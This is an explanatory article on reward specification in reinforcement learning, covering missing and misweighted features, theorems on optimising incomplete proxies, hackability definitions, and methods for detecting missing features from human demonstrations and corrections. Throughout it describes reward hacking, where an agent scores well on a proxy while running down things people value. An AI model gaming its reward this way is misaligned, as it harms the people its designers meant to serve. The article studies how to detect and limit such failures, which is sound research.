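# How to detect missing features in a reward function and choose which to add

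## Reward features and what counts as a missing one

In reinforcement learning, a program searches for behaviour that scores well under a rule its designer provides, called the reward function. The program, together with any robot or vehicle it controls, is the agent. The reward function gives a number to each state of the world or each course of action. It usually calculates this number from features, which are measurable aspects of a state or course of action, such as the distance to an obstacle or the time a journey takes. If people care about something that no feature measures, it cannot affect the score, so the agent can score well while doing something nobody wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

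Noticing that a feature is missing, identifying it, and deciding whether it is worth adding are three separate tasks. Roboticists have the most exact methods for all three, largely because they often use reward functions simple enough to check by hand.

A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent passes through in one attempt at a task, and a policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the standard formal setting, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

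### The linear reward

The simplest useful reward function is a weighted sum of features:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Here φ (phi) is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. Each weight sets how much its feature raises or lowers the reward. To score a trajectory, one adds up each feature's values along the way, multiplies each total by its weight, and sums the results.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this form in an early method for learning from examples, described in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating case was highway driving, with features such as whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. They remarked that although they could drive competently, they did not believe they could write down the right weights for "driving well". More recently, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use the same form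 in *Asking Smarter Questions* for a robot arm that carries cups and kitchen utensils. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), language models write the features as short Python functions, and a later step combines them linearly.

In a linear reward, omitting a feature has the same effect on the score as giving it a weight of zero. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of a car whose reward counts progress towards the destination but leaves out passenger comfort, so nothing in the reward discourages violent acceleration. In practice, a designer or a learning algorithm can adjust a zero weight, but a missing feature has no weight to adjust.

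### Three routes past a laptop

The running example is a small version of a robot-arm task from *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022). A robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a table where someone has left a laptop. It can take one of three routes, each with a length and a closeness score, which is higher the closer the cup comes to the laptop. The person wants a short trip and dislikes a unit of closeness twice as much as a unit of length, so the true reward is −length − 2 × closeness.

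| Route | Length | Closeness to laptop | True reward | Length-only proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1.0 | 0.8 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| Detour | 1.3 | 0.1 | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Long way round | 2.0 | 0.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 |

The true reward is the function that would express what the people concerned want, and usually nobody has written it down. The proxy reward is the function the agent actually receives. Here the designer has supplied a proxy that scores only length, so the direct route, which takes the coffee right past the keyboard, scores best. Under the true reward, that route is the worst and the detour is the best.

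There isn't always a single true reward function. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes users who hold mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do. For such a user, there may be no single reward function that produces the expected behaviour both in the world as the user pictures it and as the agent models it. The laptop example avoids this problem by assuming that the person and the robot agree about the three routes.

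### Learning a reward from choices

Since people can rarely write down the true reward, much of the field tries to infer it from what they do. In a demonstration, a person shows how to do the task, for instance by guiding the robot's arm along the detour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such observed behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) treats this as the problem of finding the reward function that an observed, optimal policy is optimising. A pairwise comparison takes less work from the person, who picks the better of two trajectories the robot shows.

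Behaviour alone almost never determines the reward. Arora and Doshi point out that many reward functions explain the same observations, including the useless one that gives zero to everything. Suppose the robot in the three-route example does have a closeness feature, and its reward is minus length minus c times closeness, with c unknown. A person who demonstrates the detour shows only that c is above about 0.43, since the detour is best at any such value. If the same person then says that the long way round is better than the direct route, c must be above about 1.43. Values as different as 2, the true one, and 200 satisfy both conditions.

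People are also inconsistent, so most methods treat a choice as evidence and not as proof. The usual model gives each option a probability proportional to exp(βR):

P(option) = exp(β · R(option)) / sum of exp(β · R) over all the options

The rationality coefficient, β (beta), measures how consistently a person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, so each route has a one-in-three chance. At β = 1 the true rewards in the table give the detour 55%, the long way round 27% and the direct route 18%. At β = 5 the detour gets 97%. For a comparison between two options, the same formula is known as the Bradley-Terry model, and at β = 1 the person prefers the detour to the direct route three times in four. Only the product of β and the weights enters the formula, so a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can have the same choice probabilities as a careful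 person with mild ones.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that this one model covers many kinds of human input. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have shown. When a person switches a robot off, the options are switching it off and letting it carry on. The paper also derives the formula from the fairly weak assumption that the person gets, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, while assuming as little as possible beyond that. A wider margin means a lower β.

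A robot can infer the wrong reward from a person's choice if it is mistaken about which options the person had. For example, someone might take a long route because a chair blocked the shorter one. If the robot believes the shorter route was open, it will infer that the person prefers long routes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies errors of this type and finds that, in the most extreme case, the robot's estimate shifts strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. So when a choice looks inexplicable, the robot may be missing a feature, or it may be wrong about the available options.

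### The definition of a missing feature

Loosely, a missing feature is one that the true reward depends on and that the proxy has no means of scoring. The exact version is about rankings. A set of features is missing something when no choice of weights on those features reproduces the person's rankings of the options. ("Ranking" here means which option the person would pick more often, so an occasional slip does not count against the features.)

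With length as the only feature, the three routes meet this definition. Let w be the weight on length. The detour beats the direct route only if 1.3w > 1.0w, which requires a positive w, and beats the long way round only if 1.3w > 2.0w, which requires a negative w. No weight satisfies both conditions. A negative weight ranks the direct route first, a positive weight ranks the long way round first, and a weight of zero ties all three. This happens because a weighted sum of one feature always has its best value at one end of the feature's range, and the detour's length is between the other two.

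Both comparisons are needed to show this. If the person had only compared the detour with the direct route, a weight of +1 on length would have fitted the data perfectly, and the robot would have inferred that people like long journeys.

The ranking criterion can also be used as a practical check. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes looking for a pair of trajectories that a reward function orders differently from the people it is meant to serve. Its test pair was a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination and a car that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash higher. One failed comparison shows that a reward function is flawed but doesn't identify the flaw, since the collision penalty could be either too small or missing. Showing that a feature is missing requires showing that no weighting of the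 existing features would match people's rankings, as in the argument about w above.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a learner that sees only some of the features, or some blend of them, while the true reward is linear in the full set. If part of the true reward falls outside what the learner sees, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every nonzero weighting of the learner's features. The proof assumes that the feature totals policies can achieve form a solid region with a smooth boundary. Each point on such a boundary is optimal for exactly one direction of the weights, so any error in direction moves the optimum. With only three discrete routes, a reward that is missing a feature can still pick the best one. If the detour were 0.9 long instead of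 1.3, for example, the length-only proxy would correctly choose it, even with the laptop still missing from the reward.

### The case of the bent curve

Every reward so far has been linear, and the argument about w fails without that restriction. For example, a nonlinear reward that depends only on length could rise from −2.6 at length 1.0 to a peak of −1.5 at length 1.3, then fall by one for each further unit of length, reaching −2.2 at length 2.0. This curve matches the true reward exactly on all three routes without using the laptop's position, so no feature is missing by the ranking criterion.

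Now someone moves the laptop next to the detour. Closeness becomes 0.1 on the direct route, 0.8 on the detour and 0.1 on the long way round, and the true rewards become −1.2, −2.9 and −2.2. The lengths have not changed, so the curve still ranks the detour first, although it is now the worst of the three. No function of length can match the person's rankings in both layouts, because the person ranks the detour above the direct route in one and below it in the other, while the two lengths stay the same.

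Whether a feature is "missing" therefore depends on the class of reward functions one allows and the range of situations one cares about. The original layout is enough to show that length alone is an inadequate feature set if only weighted sums are allowed, but showing this takes a second layout if any function of length is allowed. Bobu and colleagues make the general point that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, whether the function applied to them is a weighted sum or something as powerful as a neural network.

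A neural network can learn the reward from the raw state, including the positions of the cup and the laptop, instead of from hand-picked features. In a sense nothing observable is then missing, but such a flexible function can explain a few demonstrations in many ways. If someone steers a cup around a laptop, the robot can't tell whether they meant to avoid the laptop, keep the cup upright or follow a curved path. Bobu and colleagues report that rewards learned this way need large amounts of varied data and generalise badly far from the demonstrations. The bent curve has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its perfect fit depends on the laptop staying where it was.

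### Faults that look similar

Several other faults can produce the same coffee-over-the-keyboard behaviour, and they need different repairs.

A wrong weight is the fault most similar to a missing feature. Suppose the proxy includes closeness but gives it a weight of −0.3 when it should be −2. The direct route then scores −1.24 and the detour −1.33, so the robot takes the direct route, just as it would with no closeness feature. Watching the robot on this table therefore can't show which fault the proxy has. Unlike a missing feature, a wrong weight can be fixed by adjusting the existing weights. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this kind of fault misweighting, meaning that the proxy and the true reward capture the same concerns but differ on their relative importance.

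A feature is badly measured when the designer had the right concern in mind but chose a poor measure of it. Pan and colleagues give the example of a traffic controller meant to cut commuting times, whose reward uses average vehicle speed instead. The two usually improve together, but holding a car motionless on a slip road can raise the average speed of everyone else while its passengers wait. By the ranking criterion, this counts as something missing, since no weight on speed will recover the ranking by commuting time. It still deserves its own name because the repair is to replace a measurement whose purpose the designer already knows. The boundary is not sharp. Pan and colleagues class a simulated COVID policy reward that ignores political cost as a case where the proxy and true rewards use different measures for the same concept, but on the definition here it is a plain missing feature.

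An underspecified feature is one the system can measure but whose weight the available data do not settle. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person demonstrating how to carry a coffee cup concentrates on keeping it upright and carries it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have found it too hard to keep track of everything at once. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own β. The probability of a demonstration then depends on each feature's weight multiplied by its β, so when β is near zero, every possible weight fits the data equally well, and the data cannot distinguish indifference from inattention. More data of the right kind can settle the weight of an underspecified feature, but no amount of data can settle the weight of a feature the robot does not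 compute.

An irrelevant feature is one that the system can measure but that does not affect the true reward. For example, the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* can track its distance to an apple on the table, but the person does not care about the apple. The feature is harmless if its learned weight is zero. With only a few demonstrations, the weight may not be zero, because the cup may happen to have stayed away from the apple in all of them. Adding every conceivable feature to avoid omissions can therefore make the learned reward depend on irrelevant ones.

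Methods that track uncertainty about the weights do not automatically detect a missing feature. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, observe that such methods infer which of the robot's candidate rewards is correct without checking whether any of them is. In their example, a person keeps pushing the robot's arm down because cups should be carried close to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. A standard learner treats each push as information about the features it does have.

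### Why designers leave features out

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on the economics and law of contracts to argue that omissions from a reward function are closer to the normal condition than to carelessness. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, and economists and lawyers concluded decades ago that people can hardly ever write one. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward functions are hardly ever complete either, and the paper matches the known reasons for gaps in contracts to reasons for gaps in rewards. Four of these reasons apply well to the coffee robot.

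- Nobody thought of it. The designer tested the robot on an empty table and never pictured a laptop there.
- It was costly to write. The designer did think of laptops, and also of phones, paperwork, sleeping cats and hearing aids, and decided against spending a month on features for all of them.
- It could not be measured. A contract leaves out what a court could not verify. A reward leaves out what the robot's sensors cannot detect or what nobody knows how to compute. The procedure in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* has this filter built in: after collecting objectives, it checks which ones are measurable from what the agent observes.
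- Revision was planned. Parties sometimes sign a deliberately incomplete contract because they expect to know more later. A designer may likewise release a length-only robot and wait for the complaints.

These causes call for different responses. If nobody thought of the laptop, the designer needs an outside source of suggestions. If the designer considered it and judged it not worth including, the question is how much priority it deserves, on which economists have results. A concern that can't be measured needs a new sensor or a proxy, and the proxy may measure it badly. Planned revision depends on a way to notice that something has gone wrong, preferably before any coffee is spilled.

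The parallel has limits, some of which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out. Contracting parties also leave gaps for strategic reasons, for instance to avoid revealing private information, but designers do not bargain strategically with their robots. The bigger difference is that courts, employers and ordinary manners supply unwritten terms for a human's contract but not for a robot's reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI accidents, in which a robot earns reward for moving boxes across a room and a vase turns up in its path. A human mover would walk around the vase even if the contract did not mention it, but the robot's reward covers only the boxes. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible prompt-response pair.

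## How much damage an omitted feature can do

Leaving the laptop out of the reward function lowers the coffee robot's true reward by 1.1 units, from −1.5 on the detour to −2.6 on the direct route. The loss is small partly because the robot has only three routes to choose from. An agent with more options and more ability to search through them could raise its score in ways that do far more harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which the harm has no limit.

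### A proxy that mentions only some attributes

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people value. Utility, U(s), serves as the true reward. It is continuous and always increases when any attribute increases.

Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute. Once the resources are fully used, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute i has a lower bound, bᵢ.

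The designer gives the agent a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The agent then moves the world continuously through feasible states and raises the proxy as high as the resources allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the agent behaves, so their results hold for any path it takes through those states.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 shows that if the proxy rises with every attribute it mentions, and the state settles at some point s\*, then every unmentioned attribute k ends at its minimum, s\*ₖ = bₖ. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this isn't necessarily a bad outcome. The minimum may be tolerable, and the gains elsewhere may be worth it.

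Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the outcome is bad without limit. They call optimisation "u-costly" if it is guaranteed to bring utility down to u or lower in the long run. The theorem is an equivalence between two statements:

- For every number u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
- For every u, every continuous proxy that rises with each of its J < L attributes, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

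Compact means closed and bounded. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or has utility below u. This holds, for example, when U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, C rises at no less than some minimum rate, and each further unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less utility than the last, approaching zero.

The argument from the first statement to the second is short, and each step uses one of the premises.

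1. Pick any u, however low. Among the feasible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. Call that score m. (Compactness guarantees that such a state exists.)
2. Starting from that state, cut an unmentioned attribute slightly. The lower bound has to be low enough to leave room for this.
3. The cut frees resources, because C rises with every attribute. Spend them on a mentioned attribute.
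4. The proxy score is now above m, since the proxy counts the gain and ignores the cut. But m was the best score available at utility u or better, so the new state must have utility below u.
5. An agent that optimises without limit eventually scores above m, and every state with such a score has utility below u.

How low the bounds must be depends on u. For any particular set of lower bounds, the worst outcome may be mild. "Arbitrarily bad" means only that lowering the bounds permits worse outcomes.

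### A recommender with two attributes out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only A and B in the proxy.

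Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), no attribute can fall below zero, and the agent raises A and B together while C and D fall together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell specify only that diversity and well-being start high, so the exact starting values and the lower bound of zero are illustrative.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
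| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete proxy helps a lot at first, because revenue and engagement start low. Shifting resources towards them raises utility to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), the highest value the constraint allows. Shifting more resources after that lowers utility. When the proxy reaches 14, which is 99% of its maximum, people are still no worse off than at the start, so the whole net loss comes from the last 1%.

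That loss is only about 1.9 units, and it depends on the starting state. The same final state would have higher utility than a start at (1, 1, 1, 9.8), where utility is 12.8.

Allowing negative values would not make this version worse, because the square of −1 uses as much of the budget as the square of +1, so the agent gains nothing by going below zero. The theorem needs a constraint under which cutting an attribute always frees some of the budget. Suppose instead that each unit below zero frees one unit of the budget, and that the lower bounds on C and D are −50. The agent drives both to −50, which raises the budget for A² + B² from 100 to 200. A and B reach 10 each, the proxy reaches 20, and utility is −80. With lower bounds of −5,000, utility falls to about −9,900. The agent keeps lowering C and D for smaller and smaller gains in A and B because the proxy omits C and D.

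### When the premises fail

The premise that matters most in practice is unlimited optimisation. An agent that stops at (5, 5, 5, 5) does only good, but it can't tell from the proxy alone that it should stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions on how optimisation shifts behaviour, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best stopping point, but finding it still takes some information about the true reward.

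In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes is safe only if the objective carries an enormous amount of information about what people want. The amount is roughly what it takes to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case the first ones prove unattainable. They also prove a more optimistic result. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy objective that, when optimised to some limited degree, does better than the best an agent could do knowing nothing about people's preferences or its environment.

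The pessimistic proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. That is a strong assumption for rewards built from features, since learning that people dislike coffee near laptops tells us about the value of many outcomes at once. Marklund and his co-authors also consider the case where outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement stays very large.

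Even unlimited optimisation of a proxy is sometimes harmless. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error and compares which of the two produces more extreme values. If the goal does, choosing ever higher proxy scores mostly finds outcomes that are also good by the true goal. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

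The second premise is that attributes compete. If the laptop is beside the longer route, the shortest route is also the safest, and a robot that scores only length does no damage. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) points out that in economic models of workers with several tasks, effort on one task can make effort on another harder or easier. If good conversations made the community healthier without extra effort, optimising conversation quality (B) would also raise community health (D), and cutting D would free no resources for B.

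Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a milder kind of competition, in which an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among dimensions of quality. The agent's evaluation covers only some of these dimensions, but the agent also gives some weight to what its designer wants. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort than it should into the uncovered dimensions, and typically puts in less. The shortfall shrinks when effort on a covered dimension also improves an uncovered one, but it disappears only if the two are perfectly linked.

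Effort cannot be negative in this model, which limits the damage because the agent can neglect a dimension but can't dismantle what is already there. Suppose two dimensions are equally valued and quality in each is the square root of effort. If the evaluation covers one of them and drives half of the agent's behaviour, effort is split 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50, and total quality falls by 5%. If the agent abandons the uncovered dimension, total quality falls by 29%. Much of the alarming part of Theorem 2 therefore comes from letting the agent run down things that people already have.

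Theorem 2 also assumes that nothing discourages the agent from changing the features the proxy omits. Suppose the recommender had to hold diversity and well-being at 7. Any gain in the proxy would then be a gain in utility, but A² + B² could be no more than 2. The starting point (1, 1) is already the best option within that limit, so the agent could not improve on it. Penalties for changing omitted features restrict the agent in the same way, but less strictly. The designer can instead keep revising the proxy to include whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of resource.

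Another criticism is that the model covers only proxies that drop attributes. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, credit this point to Neth and show that a proxy can depend on every attribute and still be catastrophic. They also give a simpler example without attributes, in which an agent sets two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last setting causes a crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1, so it causes the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that such a proxy could pass a test of overall agreement, but they do not show that training is likely to produce one. The example is still a reason to doubt that a complete list of features is enough for safety.

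### Hackable proxies

Theorem 2 describes the end of a long optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask an earlier question: can any improvement in the proxy make things worse? Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

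J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and a policy change that raises the score on one never lowers the score on the other.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. The table shows three of them, followed by a randomised policy that is not one of the eight.

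| Policy | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin; clean the attic on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Adding the bedroom gives [1, 1, 0], which is unhackable over the eight policies even though it still omits the kitchen. If one policy scores higher than another on this proxy, it cleans at least one more of the two included rooms. Skipping the kitchen loses it at most one point, so its true reward is never lower.

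The proxy is unhackable only if the kitchen is worth no more than each of the other rooms. If the kitchen were worth 1.5, the proxy would rank the attic above the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the kitchen. Even an unhackable proxy may not be good enough, since a robot that never enters the kitchen can still get the maximum reward under [1, 1, 0].

### Why randomised policies change the result

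Allowing the coin toss makes the repaired proxy hackable again, although neither the house nor the owner's wishes have changed. Under [1, 1, 0], the coin toss scores 0.5 and cleaning the kitchen scores 0, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1. When the choice was between whole rooms, any gain on the proxy was at least one point, enough to make up for the loss of the kitchen, but randomising allows smaller gains.

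The general theorem of Skalse and colleagues extends this to every finite environment. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. When the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can randomise its actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Otherwise, their weights differ enough that some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't help, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

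Skalse and colleagues prove that, over any finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. A set of two policies shows why the condition is needed, since a second reward function can only rank them in the same order as the first, reverse that order or tie them. The paper also proves the pessimistic theorem by a more general method, which covers errors in an agent's model of the world as well.

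Hackability is of limited use for deciding which features to add because it is a yes-or-no property. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy that omits one minor feature is hackable, just like one that omits nearly everything, and no addition counts as progress until the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy doesn't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition is strict partly because it counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy doesn't reward solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to find a policy that solves it while learning to wash dishes.

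### Damage measured from a starting point

Later work judges a proxy by comparing what happens when an agent optimises it with some ordinary alternative. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares it with the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Anything below that value is detrimental, and how catastrophic it is depends on how far it falls towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the recommender would otherwise have stayed at 16, ending at 14.1 is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic.

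Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters, and they call the proxy hackable if optimising it fully can leave true reward below the base policy's. Their main theorem gives a guarantee for agents that stay close to the base policy:

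true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, r is the correlation, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's states and actions depart from the base policy's. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the true reward must have improved once the proxy has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations. The correlation can be high simply because an omitted feature hardly varied under the base policy. Much of the protection therefore comes from the χ² term, which grows as the agent moves into unfamiliar situations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by training an agent against a set of sufficiently correlated proxies instead of one.

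Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on the COVID policy simulation, where the proxy reward omits political cost. The base policy had a true reward of −12.3. Optimising the proxy with no penalty for departing from the base policy lowered the true reward to −29.6, while the best run with such a penalty reached −10.2. An agent trained on the true reward reached −2.7. The penalty therefore prevented the damage, but gave only about a fifth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward.

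## Detecting a missing feature from human choices the reward cannot explain

Measuring how much damage an omitted feature does requires the true reward. People's choices are easier to obtain, and they can reveal an omission. If no weighting of the robot's features makes a person's choices likely, the feature set may be incomplete. This misfit test uses the same idea as the ranking criterion for a missing feature, but it works with probabilities, so a robot can run it on a few imperfect choices.

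### The misfit test on the three routes

Suppose the person takes the detour every time, and the robot's only feature is length. Let v be β multiplied by the weight on length. The exponential choice formula, often called the Boltzmann model, gives

P(detour) = exp(1.3v) / (exp(1.0v) + exp(1.3v) + exp(2.0v))

The robot can raise the detour's probability to at most about 0.35, by setting v ≈ −0.85. Picking at random would give 0.33. Even at v ≈ −0.85, the model gives the direct route a higher probability, 45%, because no weight on length can rank the detour first.

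Adding closeness to the laptop changes the picture. The table shows the probability of the detour under each reward.

| β | −length | −length − 2 × closeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.999 |

The fit keeps improving as β rises when both features are included, but with length alone it peaks just below β = 1 and then falls sharply. A robot that fits β to the data will therefore estimate a low value when the laptop is missing from its features, even though the person has been perfectly consistent.

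A single detour is weak evidence, because it is only 2.8 times as likely under the better reward as under the best length-only reward. For ten detours in a row, the ratio is about 34,000.

### Estimating β together with the weights

A method that fixes β in advance can strongly favour one candidate even when all of them fit badly. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm that helps a user reach one of two known goals. When the arm was given the ideal path to a third, unknown goal, the probability it assigned to one of the known goals quickly rose to 1. A robot that set its level of help by that probability would have taken all control from the user. This happens because the method divides the movement's probability under each known goal by the total. If a movement has a probability of one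 in a thousand under one goal and one in a million under the other, the first goal gets 99.9%.

In their 2020 paper on demonstrations and corrections, Bobu and colleagues treat β, which they call situational confidence, as a second unknown. Their method for demonstrations has four steps.

1. List the candidates. With three features, they used 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and gave every pair the same initial probability. Since only the product of β and the weights affects choices, they scaled each set of weights to length one, so that values of β are comparable.
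2. For each pair, calculate how likely the demonstration is. The formula needs a sum over every trajectory the person could have shown. They approximated it with 1,500 trajectories, each optimised for a randomly chosen weighting.
3. Multiply each pair's probability by this likelihood, and rescale so that the total is one. Repeat for each further demonstration.
4. Find the most probable β for each set of weights. If it is below some threshold ε (epsilon) for all of them, raise a flag.

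When route length is the only feature in the three-route example, the only unit-norm weights are −1 and +1. The best β is 0.85 for −1 and 0 for +1, so neither weight explains the detours. Once the robot also has the closeness feature, the best β for weights near the true ones is the highest value in the robot's range.

A robot that flags an input can stop and ask for clarification, or discard the input and carry on. It can also plan with its updated beliefs, which protects it automatically because a demonstration with a β of zero doesn't change its beliefs about the weights.

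Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop.

| Instruction | Robot has the feature? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 demonstrations gave a high β on the right weights |
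| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every weighting |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave a high β on the laptop feature |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | One demonstration gave no clear answer, but all 12 together did |

In the laptop case, the estimate of β was about 100 from the best single demonstration but about 1 from all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. The method still found the right weights. The difficulty in the last case came from the designers' definition of the feature, which added up the distance to the table along the whole path. Under that definition, the ideal motion drops straight to the tabletop and skims along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot treated as noise.

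### Learning less from a push that makes no sense

A push on a moving arm contains less information than a full demonstration, and the robot has to respond at once. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person pushing a robot's cup-carrying arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the cup's height, so a standard learner infers that the person wants the cup at a different height.

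The method detects a missing feature from how hard a person pushes the robot. People generally try not to push harder than they need to, so if an easier push would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, the person was probably trying to change something else.

1. Work out how the push would change the rest of the trajectory, and how that would change each known feature.
2. Find the smallest push, u\*, that would have produced the same feature changes.
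3. Compare it with the actual push, u, to estimate β as k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)), where k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push.
4. Convert this estimate into a probability, p, that the known features explain the push. The conversion uses earlier pushes for which the experimenters knew what people were trying to correct.
5. Change the weights by α × p × (features after the push − features before it), where α is a step size.

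For example, suppose the robot's only feature is height and a person can push in two directions, down and sideways. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has a squared size of 25. Pushing 3 units straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, with a squared size of 9. The difference is 16, so the estimate of β is 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06. If the sideways part had been only half a unit, the estimate would have been 4. A standard learner changes the height weight equally in both cases because the cup drops equally far, but the new rule changes it much less after the push with 4 units sideways.

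To check the estimates, the researchers recorded single pushes from 12 people who were correcting the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. They then recalculated β as if the robot had only some of these features, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained. The estimates were close to zero for unexplained pushes and significantly higher for explained ones (p = 0.0017). The unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that treated every push as explained would have learned the wrong thing from them.

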